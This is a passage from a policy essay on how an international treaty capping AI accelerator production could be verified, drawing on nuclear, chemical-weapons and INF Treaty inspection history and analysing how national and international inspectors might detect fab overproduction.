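The way South Korea organized its safeguards work made such dependence likely. The technical staff who supported the ministry belonged to the Technology Center for Nuclear Control, which was then part of KAERI, so they worked for the institute whose material they were helping to account for. The IAEA did not report whether they knew about the experiments. After the disclosure, the government moved their work out of KAERI, and since 2006 a separate body, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, has been responsible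 for it. This removes an obvious conflict of interest but would not stop a government that wanted to hide something.

On 26 November 2004, the IAEA's board called South Korea's failure to report its nuclear experiments "of serious concern" (IAEA 2004). It also noted that the quantities of material were small, the experiments did not appear to have continued, and South Korea was now cooperating. The Arms Control Association reports that the board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, despite widespread speculation that it would. The main consequence for South Korea was therefore embarrassment. A lenient response may encourage other governments to confess, but it also lowers the expected penalty for concealing small violations.

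### Neighbours who share the inspection

Some countries have placed another inspectorate between their national authorities and the IAEA. The oldest is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Six countries founded it in 1957, and it now covers the European Union. Inspectors from the European Commission check nuclear plants in every member state, and operators send their accounts to the Commission, which reports to the IAEA. A government that wanted to hide material would have to deceive inspectors who do not work for it, or persuade them to keep quiet.

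Euratom can also penalise a company without relying on its home government to find the breach. In 1990, after a German fuel manufacturer mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States, the Commission ordered outside administrators to take over the company temporarily. But under the treaty, the Commission and the company's home state must agree on the administrators.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was new, Euratom's members wanted the IAEA to rely largely on their inspectors. The Soviet Union and others objected that this would amount to a group of allies inspecting itself. Under the agreement that took effect in 1977, the IAEA observes Euratom's inspections but can also make its own measurements and draws its own conclusions. The two organisations have shared more of the work since 1992, including instruments and laboratory analysis. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it had approved software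 developed with the European Commission for reviewing monitoring data at more than 20 additional sites.

Brazil and Argentina set up a different arrangement in 1991. Both had run secret enrichment programmes under military governments, and each had reason to worry about the other's. Their joint agency, ABACC, sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Most inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear sector and join ABACC only for missions. This gives ABACC experienced staff at low cost, but inspectors may be reluctant to criticise colleagues who will later inspect the plants where they themselves work.

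The observer swap between Japan and the Soviet Union looked similar but worked badly, because Japan gained from keeping quiet. Argentina and Brazil each had a strong reason to look carefully, because each would have been among the first to suffer if the other had built a bomb. That reason may weaken as two governments become friendlier, and both could also want to hide the same kind of activity from everyone else.

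The IAEA provides a check on this because it also inspects both countries, under a four-party agreement signed in December 1991. Marzo (2025) describes how the IAEA and ABACC have developed common procedures and shared equipment, with ABACC gradually taking on more tasks. ABACC also helped develop a safer way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, and the IAEA has been testing the method in three countries.

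Neither Brazil nor Argentina had brought an Additional Protocol into force by mid-2025. Inspectors from a neighbouring country may notice things that outsiders would miss, but ABACC does not give the IAEA the wider access that the protocol would. No member state is known to have diverted declared material to a bomb under either regional inspectorate, but this is weak evidence of how well they deter cheating, because most of their members may never have wanted to divert any.

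### Where national systems are weak

The IAEA says its safeguards still depend "to a large extent" on national and regional systems. Its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), which was circulated only to governments but has since appeared online, found that in 20 of the states with at least one facility under safeguards, the authority had only a limited ability to check operators' information before passing it on. Some authorities lacked legal powers, money, technical skill or independence from operators. In about a quarter of all states, nuclear law did not fully cover safeguards.

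Late and missing reports were another problem. In each of the seven years to 2019, the IAEA had trouble with declarations from over 30 percent of the states with an Additional Protocol in force. Of the 23 states that sent none in 2019, 16 had never sent one. Most of them had little or no nuclear material, so neglect was probably a more common cause than concealment.

The IAEA found problems even in some larger programmes, where 21 material balance areas had biased or poor measurements, or poor accounting. The amounts of missing material and related figures in these areas were too large, or drifted too consistently in one direction, to be explained by random error. After considering the other information it held, the IAEA still found no sign of diversion. It may well have been right, but a state could divert material more easily from a plant where everyone already expected the figures to be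 poor.

The IAEA's main response is to help national authorities improve. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 specialists from 147 countries, and it gave more extensive help to Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. It also sends experts to review national systems on request. This help suits an authority that lacks skills or suitable laws, but one that is too close to the plants it checks needs a reorganisation like South Korea's, which only its government can carry out. The 2019 report found only modest progress on these weaknesses over the preceding years.

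The IAEA withholds its conclusion when it has too little information or access to check a state's accounts. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual safeguards procedures. Under the original version, they did not have to send even an initial report of their material, and the IAEA could not inspect them. The IAEA's board replaced that version in 2005, but 15 states still had it at the end of 2024, and the IAEA drew no conclusion for any of them. In June 2026 it still could not draw one for the states still under the original version, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). For 2025 it also reached no conclusion on material that Iran had previously declared at several sites, because Iran's lack of cooperation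 kept inspectors from verifying it.

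## What limits international inspectors

International inspectors have less reason to certify a false count because they do not work for the government that profits from extra chips. But they need that government's permission to enter the fab. They also depend on other governments to fund them, share intelligence, and act on what they find. The IAEA's recent experience in Iran shows how much each kind of cooperation can matter.

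### Iran's closed nuclear sites

In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The stock contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's 1970s upper threshold for a bomb. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the stock, but no inspector has seen it since June 2025.

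The interruption began with a war in which Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to IAEA (2025). When the attacks began, Iran told the agency it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

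In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Grossi told the IAEA's board on 19 November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA 2025). The next day the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

Iran still refused only some inspections. By late February 2026, it had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction at Karun, Newsday reported. It kept them out of the bombed sites and the tunnels at Isfahan where it had stored highly enriched uranium. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the tunnel entrance.

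The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped once more. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in the first days of June but no declared facility after that until at least September, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran had not given the IAEA the precise location of its fourth enrichment plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the IAEA's board in November that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at Bushehr. On 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

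Iran says that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. Its ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA replies that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement and that inspectors are ready to return. IAEA chief Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, he had said that a preliminary US-Iran deal required access, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Even if Grossi is right about the law, his inspectors can't enter without Iran's cooperation.

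Iran restricted inspectors' access after its nuclear sites were bombed. Few chip-producing countries are likely to have their fabs bombed, so Iran is a poor guide to how often a host would refuse inspections, but it is more useful for judging the consequences. If a fab makes 15,000 extra accelerators a quarter and the host shuts inspectors out for 18 months, 90,000 extra chips will have been sold or installed by the time inspectors return.

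Still, an open refusal has an advantage over a false national certificate because everyone knows about it. A host that overproduces must either deceive honest, competent inspectors or exclude them and attract suspicion at once. The host tolerates a breach when G > D × S. Since exclusion can't hide that something is wrong, deterrence then depends more on S, the penalty that other governments impose.

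### Fifteen months to report a breach

The IAEA's 35-country board was slow to impose even a diplomatic penalty on Iran. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks on Iran, it found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The IAEA's statute then required the board to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the board put this off in June 2025, September 2025 and March 2026, and passed resolutions in November 2025 and June 2026 without making the report.

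The IAEA board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to three with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The board had last reported Iran 20 years earlier, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which proposed the resolution, said that Iran's cooperation had not improved after more than a year of patience.

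The delay was partly a deliberate attempt to leave room for a settlement. Pressing Iran also risked prompting it to produce more. After an earlier resolution in November 2024, Iran announced it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association. A chipmaker's host state could likewise respond to an accusation by letting the fab produce even more.

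Fifteen months is a long time in AI. At the pace Gan assumes, computing capacity would grow more than fivefold while the parties argued.

### The host's say over inspectors

A host that admits inspectors can still influence who they are. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards terms, the agency needs a country's consent to each inspector it assigns there. If the country objects, the IAEA must propose someone else. The agency's board considers the matter only when repeated refusals would impede inspections.

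In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. Inspections continued with less expertise in enrichment.

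Countries have some reason to want the right to limit inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping. A government with advanced fabs would also worry about industrial spies.

A host country could seriously weaken a chip inspectorate by rejecting a few inspectors, because few people outside the industry can interpret a fab's test data. If it rejected the best yield engineers, the remaining inspectors might count boxes accurately but be unable to assess a claim that 15,000 accelerators had failed testing. The MIRI draft treaty gives the inspected country more control over challenge inspections than the IAEA's terms do over routine ones. Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the team, and the draft sets no limit on rejections. The technical body would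 keep lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent disputes on the day of an inspection if countries could not remove names at the last minute.

### Money and intelligence from members

The IAEA relies on voluntary payments for some of its most sensitive work. In August 2025 it put the yearly cost of verification in Iran beyond ordinary safeguards at €10.4 million. Member states were to provide €4.6 million of this as voluntary contributions, and their pledges would last only until the end of January 2026 (IAEA 2025). These sums are small for governments, so the main weakness is that a donor can easily stop paying.

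The MIRI draft avoids voluntary funding by requiring members of the Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, to pay the whole regular budget. The members would decide how to divide the bill and would have to adopt the budget by consensus, so either country could hold up money for inspecting its own fabs.

Inspectors also need governments to tell them where to look, and even then the host state can refuse them entry. In 1992 and 1993, American satellite images helped persuade the IAEA that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

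The intelligence that member states give inspectors is sometimes wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain had cited the alleged attempts in arguing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. An inspectorate therefore needs enough expertise of its own to reject false intelligence, even from a powerful member.

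Scher and colleagues chose not to give their technical body an intelligence service. They thought it would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments would already be watching each other. This reasoning works for a secret superintelligence project, which every rival would want to expose, but it is less convincing for overproduction at a friendly country's fab. The American government might learn about extra accelerators from Nvidia's orders, but it would also collect tax on them, and the draft does not require it to share the information.

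The draft gives individuals some help in reporting breaches without their government's cooperation. It would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. Soviet sailors knew about the illegal whaling but had no such protection. A packaging engineer with good records could be more useful to chip inspectors than satellite imagery.

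### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors unusually strong powers on paper. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

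No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran, among others, of violating it.

Governments rarely explain why they don't request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. An accuser has to supply evidence, which may reveal how its spies obtained it. The accused can also delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused will say it has been cleared, and the accuser will look foolish. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Diplomats can avoid all this by raising their suspicions in private. After almost 30 years without a request, the first would also be a serious escalation in itself.

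The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, though there is no good way to measure this. The record shows that a right to inspect on suspicion can't be the main way to check a quota if governments are unwilling to voice suspicions. Routine visits avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

The 108-hour delay would matter less at a fab than at a chemical plant. Logic dies take months to make, so a fab could not quickly remove unfinished wafers from its production line without destroying much valuable work. It could still move finished accelerators and alter records in that time.

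### The Executive Council's veto

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their MIRI draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council, and a proposal without consensus fails. Article X explicitly applies this requirement to challenge inspections. Neither these articles nor Article XI, on disputes, requires a member under suspicion to recuse itself, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

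The same consensus rule would probably let a member block any formal finding that it had broken the agreement, because Article XI leaves that finding to the Council. A member could also protect another country. For example, the United States could veto a challenge inspection of a South Korean fab that was supplying Nvidia. South Korea itself would have no veto, because it has no seat on the Council.

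Routine monitoring of fabs falls under Article VI and would not need the Council's approval for each visit. But either member can veto a decision by the technical body that runs the monitoring. The Council also appoints the body's director-general and can recall them before their four-year term ends.

Article VI provides a partial safeguard by requiring a plant without adequate monitoring to stop making AI chips. A member that obstructed inspectors at its own fab would be breaking the agreement if the fab kept running. However, the draft does not specify who decides that monitoring is inadequate. If the technical body decides, the member could veto that decision too.

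The veto serves a political purpose, since neither country is likely to sign an agreement that lets others order inspectors into its military laboratories. Each country would also run its own verification effort alongside the technical body's, so it would still have some information if the other blocked an inspection, and it would probably take the refusal as a bad sign. Article XII allows a party to use sabotage or military force as a last resort against an illegal attempt to build superintelligence, but that threat is hard to believe as a response to a fab that is 15 percent over its quota.

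The chemical convention's rule could work even in a council of two. If the accused member could not vote, the other would decide alone, so each could in effect inspect its rival on request. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory, which would limit harassment. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree to this rule, but without it the draft's protections are weakest against the two governments most able to cheat.

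### Trade secrets inside a fab

A chipmaker has good commercial reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. Its machine settings and the order of its production steps took years of expensive trial and error to develop, and its plant may also hold unreleased designs from competing customers. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about TSMC's most advanced process.

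Arms control negotiators have a partial solution called managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must try to satisfy them in some other way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant can cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It can restrict sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, and it can let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of showing them everything.

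Most of this would also work in a fab. Wafers travel between machines in closed carriers that hold up to 25, and inspectors could count the carriers without seeing any machine settings, then open a random few to check the contents. An instrument could examine a die and report only whether it belonged to a declared accelerator, as the restricted chemical test does.

Yield is harder to protect, because anyone who knows the production counts can calculate it. If a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, and 45,000 of the 60,000 dies pass their tests, the yield is 75 percent, a figure that chipmakers do not disclose. Inspectors could keep the detailed records at the plant and report only the number of finished accelerators. The IAEA already does something similar when it examines sensitive design information on a country's premises without taking a copy.

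The IAEA's standard terms also restrict what the agency may pass on to other governments. The MIRI draft requires its inspectors to protect sensitive information, but it also says that the technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. If that information included production records, China's government would learn TSMC's yields and the American government would learn SMIC's. TSMC would have good reason to resist such inspections even if it were obeying the quota. To fix this, the parties would have to let the inspectorate withhold some evidence from them and trust its conclusions more than the draft calls for.

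A dishonest host can also use secrecy rules to hide production. If a packaging plant declares 20 rooms sensitive and inspectors may enter three at random per visit, they have a 15 percent chance of finding an undeclared line hidden in one of the 20. After four visits the chance rises to about 48 percent, as long as the plant can't predict which rooms they will choose.

### Taiwan's place in an agreement

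Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could not easily join a treaty with China, which claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities. The IAEA does not recognise Taiwan as a member state but inspects these facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Under a similar arrangement for chips, Taiwan would declare itself bound by the treaty's rules and open its fabs to inspectors without signing the treaty.

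The nuclear arrangement has worked for decades, in large part because of American pressure. IAEA inspectors were visiting Taiwan while it carried out secret nuclear weapons research. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA about the research, left for the United States. The American government then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. It had leverage because it had supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology and could stop doing so.

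The United States would have influence over TSMC, through its chip designers and its military support for Taiwan, similar to the influence it had over Taiwan's nuclear weapons program. But it would have less reason to use that influence to enforce a quota, because it would collect tax on every extra accelerator Nvidia sold, whereas it had nothing to gain from a Taiwanese bomb.

The draft requires "the nation in which the site is present" to let challenge inspectors in within 24 hours, but for a fab in Taiwan, China and Taiwan would disagree about which government that is. Taiwan would also be reluctant to admit Chinese officials to its fabs.

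TSMC could lose its business if Taiwan stays outside the treaty. Article I of the draft reserves AI chip manufacturing to parties, and Article VI presumes that nobody may sell chipmaking equipment to non-parties. The special arrangement would have to exempt Taiwan from both rules. If it did so by treating Taiwan as a party, sales of new equipment to TSMC would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so China could block every new lithography machine.

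### Rivals at the factory gate

American and Soviet inspectors had a much simpler relationship under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (the INF Treaty) because each side wanted to catch the other cheating. The treaty allowed American inspectors to live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, and Soviet inspectors to live near a former missile plant in Utah, for 13 years.

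American inspectors monitored the Votkinsk plant because it assembled a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned shorter-range one. They could weigh and measure vehicles at the gate, X-ray missile containers to check the size of the rocket stages inside, and, eight times a year, have a container opened. They stayed outside the plant, so most of what happened inside remained secret.

Both governments had strong reasons to report what their inspectors found, because overlooking a banned missile would have put their own side at risk. The banned Soviet missiles had threatened America's allies in Europe, and the American ones could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. Neither side gained from the other's extra missiles, whereas Japan, which supplied whaling observers, bought Soviet whale meat.

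China and the United States would have a comparable reason to watch each other's fabs, since each fears that the other will use extra accelerators to get ahead in AI. A country has less reason to watch a fab that supplies friendly buyers. TSMC makes chips largely for American companies, so a Chinese inspector there would be more motivated than an American one, but TSMC would also be less willing to let the Chinese inspector in.

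Gate checks would also have to be more thorough than they were for missiles. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile. A plant that made 15,000 extra accelerators in a quarter could remove them by car, at about 165 a day, so inspectors would have to search every vehicle and parcel. They would also need a complete count, because a quota allows some production and finding one accelerator would not show a violation.

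Inspectors from a rival state also depend on the host's cooperation. In March 1990, during an argument over the new X-ray machine at Votkinsk, Soviet officials moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments settled the dispute within weeks, partly because the Soviet Union had inspectors in Utah and wanted the treaty to survive.

A rival may also take years to report a suspected violation. American officials believe that in about 2008, after inspections under the INF Treaty had ended, Russia began testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

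## Dividing the inspection of a fab between national and international bodies

The host state's own inspectorate can go anywhere in the fab but may prefer not to find violations, while international inspectors can go only where the host lets them. A treaty therefore has to use the national inspectorate's powers without depending on its honesty.

### What each body can do

National inspectors work under their country's criminal law. They can get a warrant, seize a server, compare a chipmaker's declared output with its tax returns, and charge an engineer who lies. An international inspector who suspects the same engineer can ask questions and write a report. The plan by Scher and colleagues relies on such domestic powers to find existing data centres. Governments would require owners to report their chips, search distributors' sales records, interview technicians and call in the police if they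 suspected concealment, while international inspectors oversaw the work.

National inspectors can also be in the plant every day. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. An inspector who watches a packaging line all year knows what an ordinary week looks like, and one from the host country can read the notes that operators leave each other in Mandarin or Korean.

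Local inspectors cost less than international ones, but the saving is tiny compared with the price of the chips. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so four posts at each of 20 plants would need 400 inspectors. If an international inspector cost $300,000 a year, the bill would be $120 million. Spread over 10 million accelerators, that is $12 each, on a product that sells for $30,000 or more. The shortage of people who understand chip production is a more serious constraint than money.

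An inspection agency needs enough staff to use its legal powers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, makes about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use controlled goods. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. BIS has to check goods in other countries, which is harder than visiting a fab at home, but an agency can evidently miss a great deal even when it has no motive to overlook violations.

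Other governments are more likely to believe an accusation from international inspectors than one from national inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests this as a reason for the IAEA to investigate sites that intelligence agencies already know about, since those agencies keep their methods secret and serve one country. If Washington alone accused a Chinese fab of overproduction, many governments would suspect that the accusation was part of a trade dispute.

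In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification, which works through a domestic regulator. They expect inspecting states to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, and inspected states to prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets. They take no position on which is better.

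The parties could divide the inspection of a fab by task. Al Ramiah and colleagues separate enforcement, such as licensing and fines, from verification, which means checking afterwards that everyone followed the rules. Only the national agency can license a fab or shut it down, but the international inspectorate needs to do enough of the checking to calculate the fab's total chip output for itself. Scher and Thiergart judge that fab inspections with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits would be feasible in less than a year.

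### Who holds a record of each accelerator

The firms that handle an accelerator keep records of it in several countries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia names many of these firms in its 2026 annual report. They include the foundries TSMC and Samsung, the three large HBM makers, and the contractors Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. The table follows an accelerator that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan.

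| Stage | Main record | Who holds it | Matching record abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Production log for each batch of wafers | TSMC | Sales of blank wafers from Japan and elsewhere; Nvidia's orders |
| Wafer test | Map of working and faulty dies | TSMC or a test contractor | Nvidia's copy of the test data |
| Packaging | Count of dies, memory stacks and substrates used | TSMC or a packaging contractor | Memory makers' sales records in South Korea and the United States; substrate sales from Japan |
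| Final test | Result and serial number for each accelerator | TSMC or a test contractor | Nvidia's list of serial numbers |
| Shipment | Invoice, waybill and export declaration | Exporter, carrier and Taiwanese customs | Import declaration at the destination |
| Server assembly | Receiving log and parts list | Assembly contractor | Tax and customs records where the contractor's plant stands; the buyer's inventory |

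Wafer-start records are the weakest check on accelerator output. If accelerators take 12 percent of a fab's wafers, making 12 percent too many raises its total wafer use by only 1.4 percent. Wafer suppliers' sales figures would be easy to collect, since five firms supply 90 percent of the world's silicon wafers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, but they would show the same small increase.

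Nvidia's copy of the test data is much more informative, and Taiwan's government can't alter it. However, Nvidia and the US treasury both profit from extra accelerators, so inspectors would need a right to see the data even if Nvidia or the US government objected.

Packaging offers the best match. The same paper on chokepoints puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent, and packaging brings together components from several countries. Besides memory, every accelerator needs exactly one substrate, the small circuit board underneath the package. Japan is a leading source of substrates. Inspectors could therefore compare substrate sales with the memory count.

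Tracing gets harder after packaging. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the many components in boards and server racks as much harder to trace, with production spread across Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico. Avellar and Grunewald describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) how an auditor could match an export licence with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. They rate such paper checks as low in effectiveness on their own, because firms can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

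### Balancing accelerators against memory

Suppose a Taiwanese packaging plant declares one million accelerators for the year, each with eight memory stacks, as on Nvidia's B200. It should have used 8 million stacks, but its suppliers' records show that they shipped it 8.96 million. The extra 960,000 could equip 120,000 more accelerators, equal to 12 percent of the declared number. Nuclear inspectors draw up a similar balance for plutonium, but memory stacks are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly.

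The plant may have an innocent explanation:

unexplained stacks = stacks received − stacks in declared accelerators − growth in stock − scrap.

The plant may have bought stacks ahead of need. It uses about 154,000 a week, so six extra weeks of stock would account for 923,000 of the missing 960,000. Inspectors can check this by counting the stacks in its storeroom. A plant can't keep using this excuse, because after a second such year it should have twelve extra weeks of stock.

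Scrap is harder to check. When a package fails after assembly, the plant generally loses all eight stacks with it. If 3 percent of packages fail, the plant must start about 1,031,000 to finish a million, and it scraps about 247,000 stacks. To explain the whole surplus this way, it would have to claim that nearly 11 percent of its packages failed. The plant can hide roughly 10,000 accelerators with each percentage point of invented failures, so it should have to keep failed packages until inspectors have counted them.

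If inspectors find that stock grew by 400,000 and accept the 3 percent failure rate, about 313,000 stacks remain unexplained, enough for 39,000 accelerators. Some of the stacks may have been in transit at year-end or gone into other products.

A dishonest plant could also balance its memory figures by misreporting which models it made. Nvidia's H200 has six memory stacks, two fewer than the B200. If 400,000 of the declared B200s were really H200s, the plant would have saved 800,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 undeclared B200s, and the memory figures would still match. Inspectors would need Nvidia's sales by model to detect this.

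The balance fails if the supplier's government is also complicit. South Korea has a motive, since its firms would earn about $384 million by selling the 960,000 extra stacks at about $400 each. If South Korea leaves them out of its export figures, the totals will still agree. Accurate sales records from Micron, the American supplier, wouldn't help, because the whole surplus could have come from South Korean plants. Inspectors would then need a record from a country outside the arrangement, such as Japanese sales records, which should show at least 1.12 million substrates.

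For chips made in China, inspectors may not even have a foreign memory supplier's records to check. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, which gives Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to use Chinese memory. Once they do, one government controls access to the records of the memory maker, the fab, the packaging plant and the designer.

### Checking serial numbers after sale

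Buyers hold another set of records. The serial number of an accelerator made above the quota may be missing from the list the fab declared. In the example, 120,000 of the 1.12 million accelerators (10.7 percent) are undeclared. Inspectors who checked 20 accelerators, chosen at random from everywhere the plant's products had gone, would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that was not on the list.

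The fab could respond by giving each extra accelerator the serial number of a declared one. Inspectors would then need to check about 2,700 accelerators for an even chance of finding two with the same serial number. A registry in which every owner lists every chip would expose the duplicates at once. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year.

Inspectors also can't rely on labels. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in, during an inspection, for equipment that had already gone to China. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so an inspector can switch the chip on and use the key to verify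 its identity.

Random checks can find extra chips only if those chips are in the pool being sampled. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. A government that kept 120,000 extra accelerators for its own military would also keep them out of any registry.

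### Why a second inspectorate may add little

Suppose the national inspectorate has a 60 percent chance of detecting a breach and the international one has a 30 percent chance. If they work independently, the breach escapes both 28 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.7), so together they have a 72 percent chance of detecting it. Harack and colleagues give a similar example, in which a cheat with a 20 percent chance of beating one check and a 5 percent chance of beating another has only a 1 percent chance of beating both. They caution that this holds only if the checks have unrelated weaknesses.

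If national and international inspectors use the same production database, any gaps or errors in it affect both inspections. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), on audits of export controls, cites the saying "garbage in, garbage out" and advises auditors to ask what pressures their informants are under. If a fab deletes a batch from the database before either body sees it, the international count may match the national one exactly and still be too low.

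The table gives illustrative chances of detection with and without shared data.

| Situation | National body | International body | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest national body, independent data | 60% | 30% | 72% |
| Honest national body, but the international one catches only what it also catches | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Complicit national body, independent data | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Complicit national body whose data mislead the international one | 0% | 10% | 10% |

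False data can leave international inspectors worse off than no data would. They use the national agency's accounts to decide which rooms to visit and which weeks to examine, so a complicit agency can send them to the wrong ones.

The 72 percent chance of detection is misleading because a host state knows whether its own inspectorate is complicit. It may deter a fab whose government wants to catch it, but a government deciding whether to tolerate the breach faces only a 30 percent chance of being caught, or 10 percent if the international body lacks its own sources of data. If the government stands to gain $124 million, the penalty it expects if caught would have to exceed $413 million at 30 percent, or $1.24 billion at 10 percent, to deter it. Training the national inspectors to catch 80 percent of breaches would raise the combined chance of detection to 86 percent without changing the complicit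 government's calculation. Giving the international body its own sources of data would triple the chance of catching that government.

### Choosing and paying the inspectors

Private firms could provide some of these inspectors. Grunewald's proposal would require importers of certain controlled goods to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, who would mostly check that the goods had not been illegally diverted. For AI chips, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 an inspection. BIS would need only 6 to 14 staff to run the programme.

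These estimates are for finding chips that have moved, not for counting a fab's output, but they suggest that frequent inspection is affordable. The weak point is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor who failed to carry it out, but only if it learned of the failure. A chip inspectorate could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. The $12 levy per accelerator would cover 400 full-time inspectors.

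Choosing inspectors by lottery is useful even when some of them are unreliable. Suppose 20 people are qualified to inspect a packaging line and five of them would overlook a breach. If the host state could choose two inspectors, it would pick them from those five. The chance that both are unreliable is only about 5 percent if the inspectorate draws them at random.

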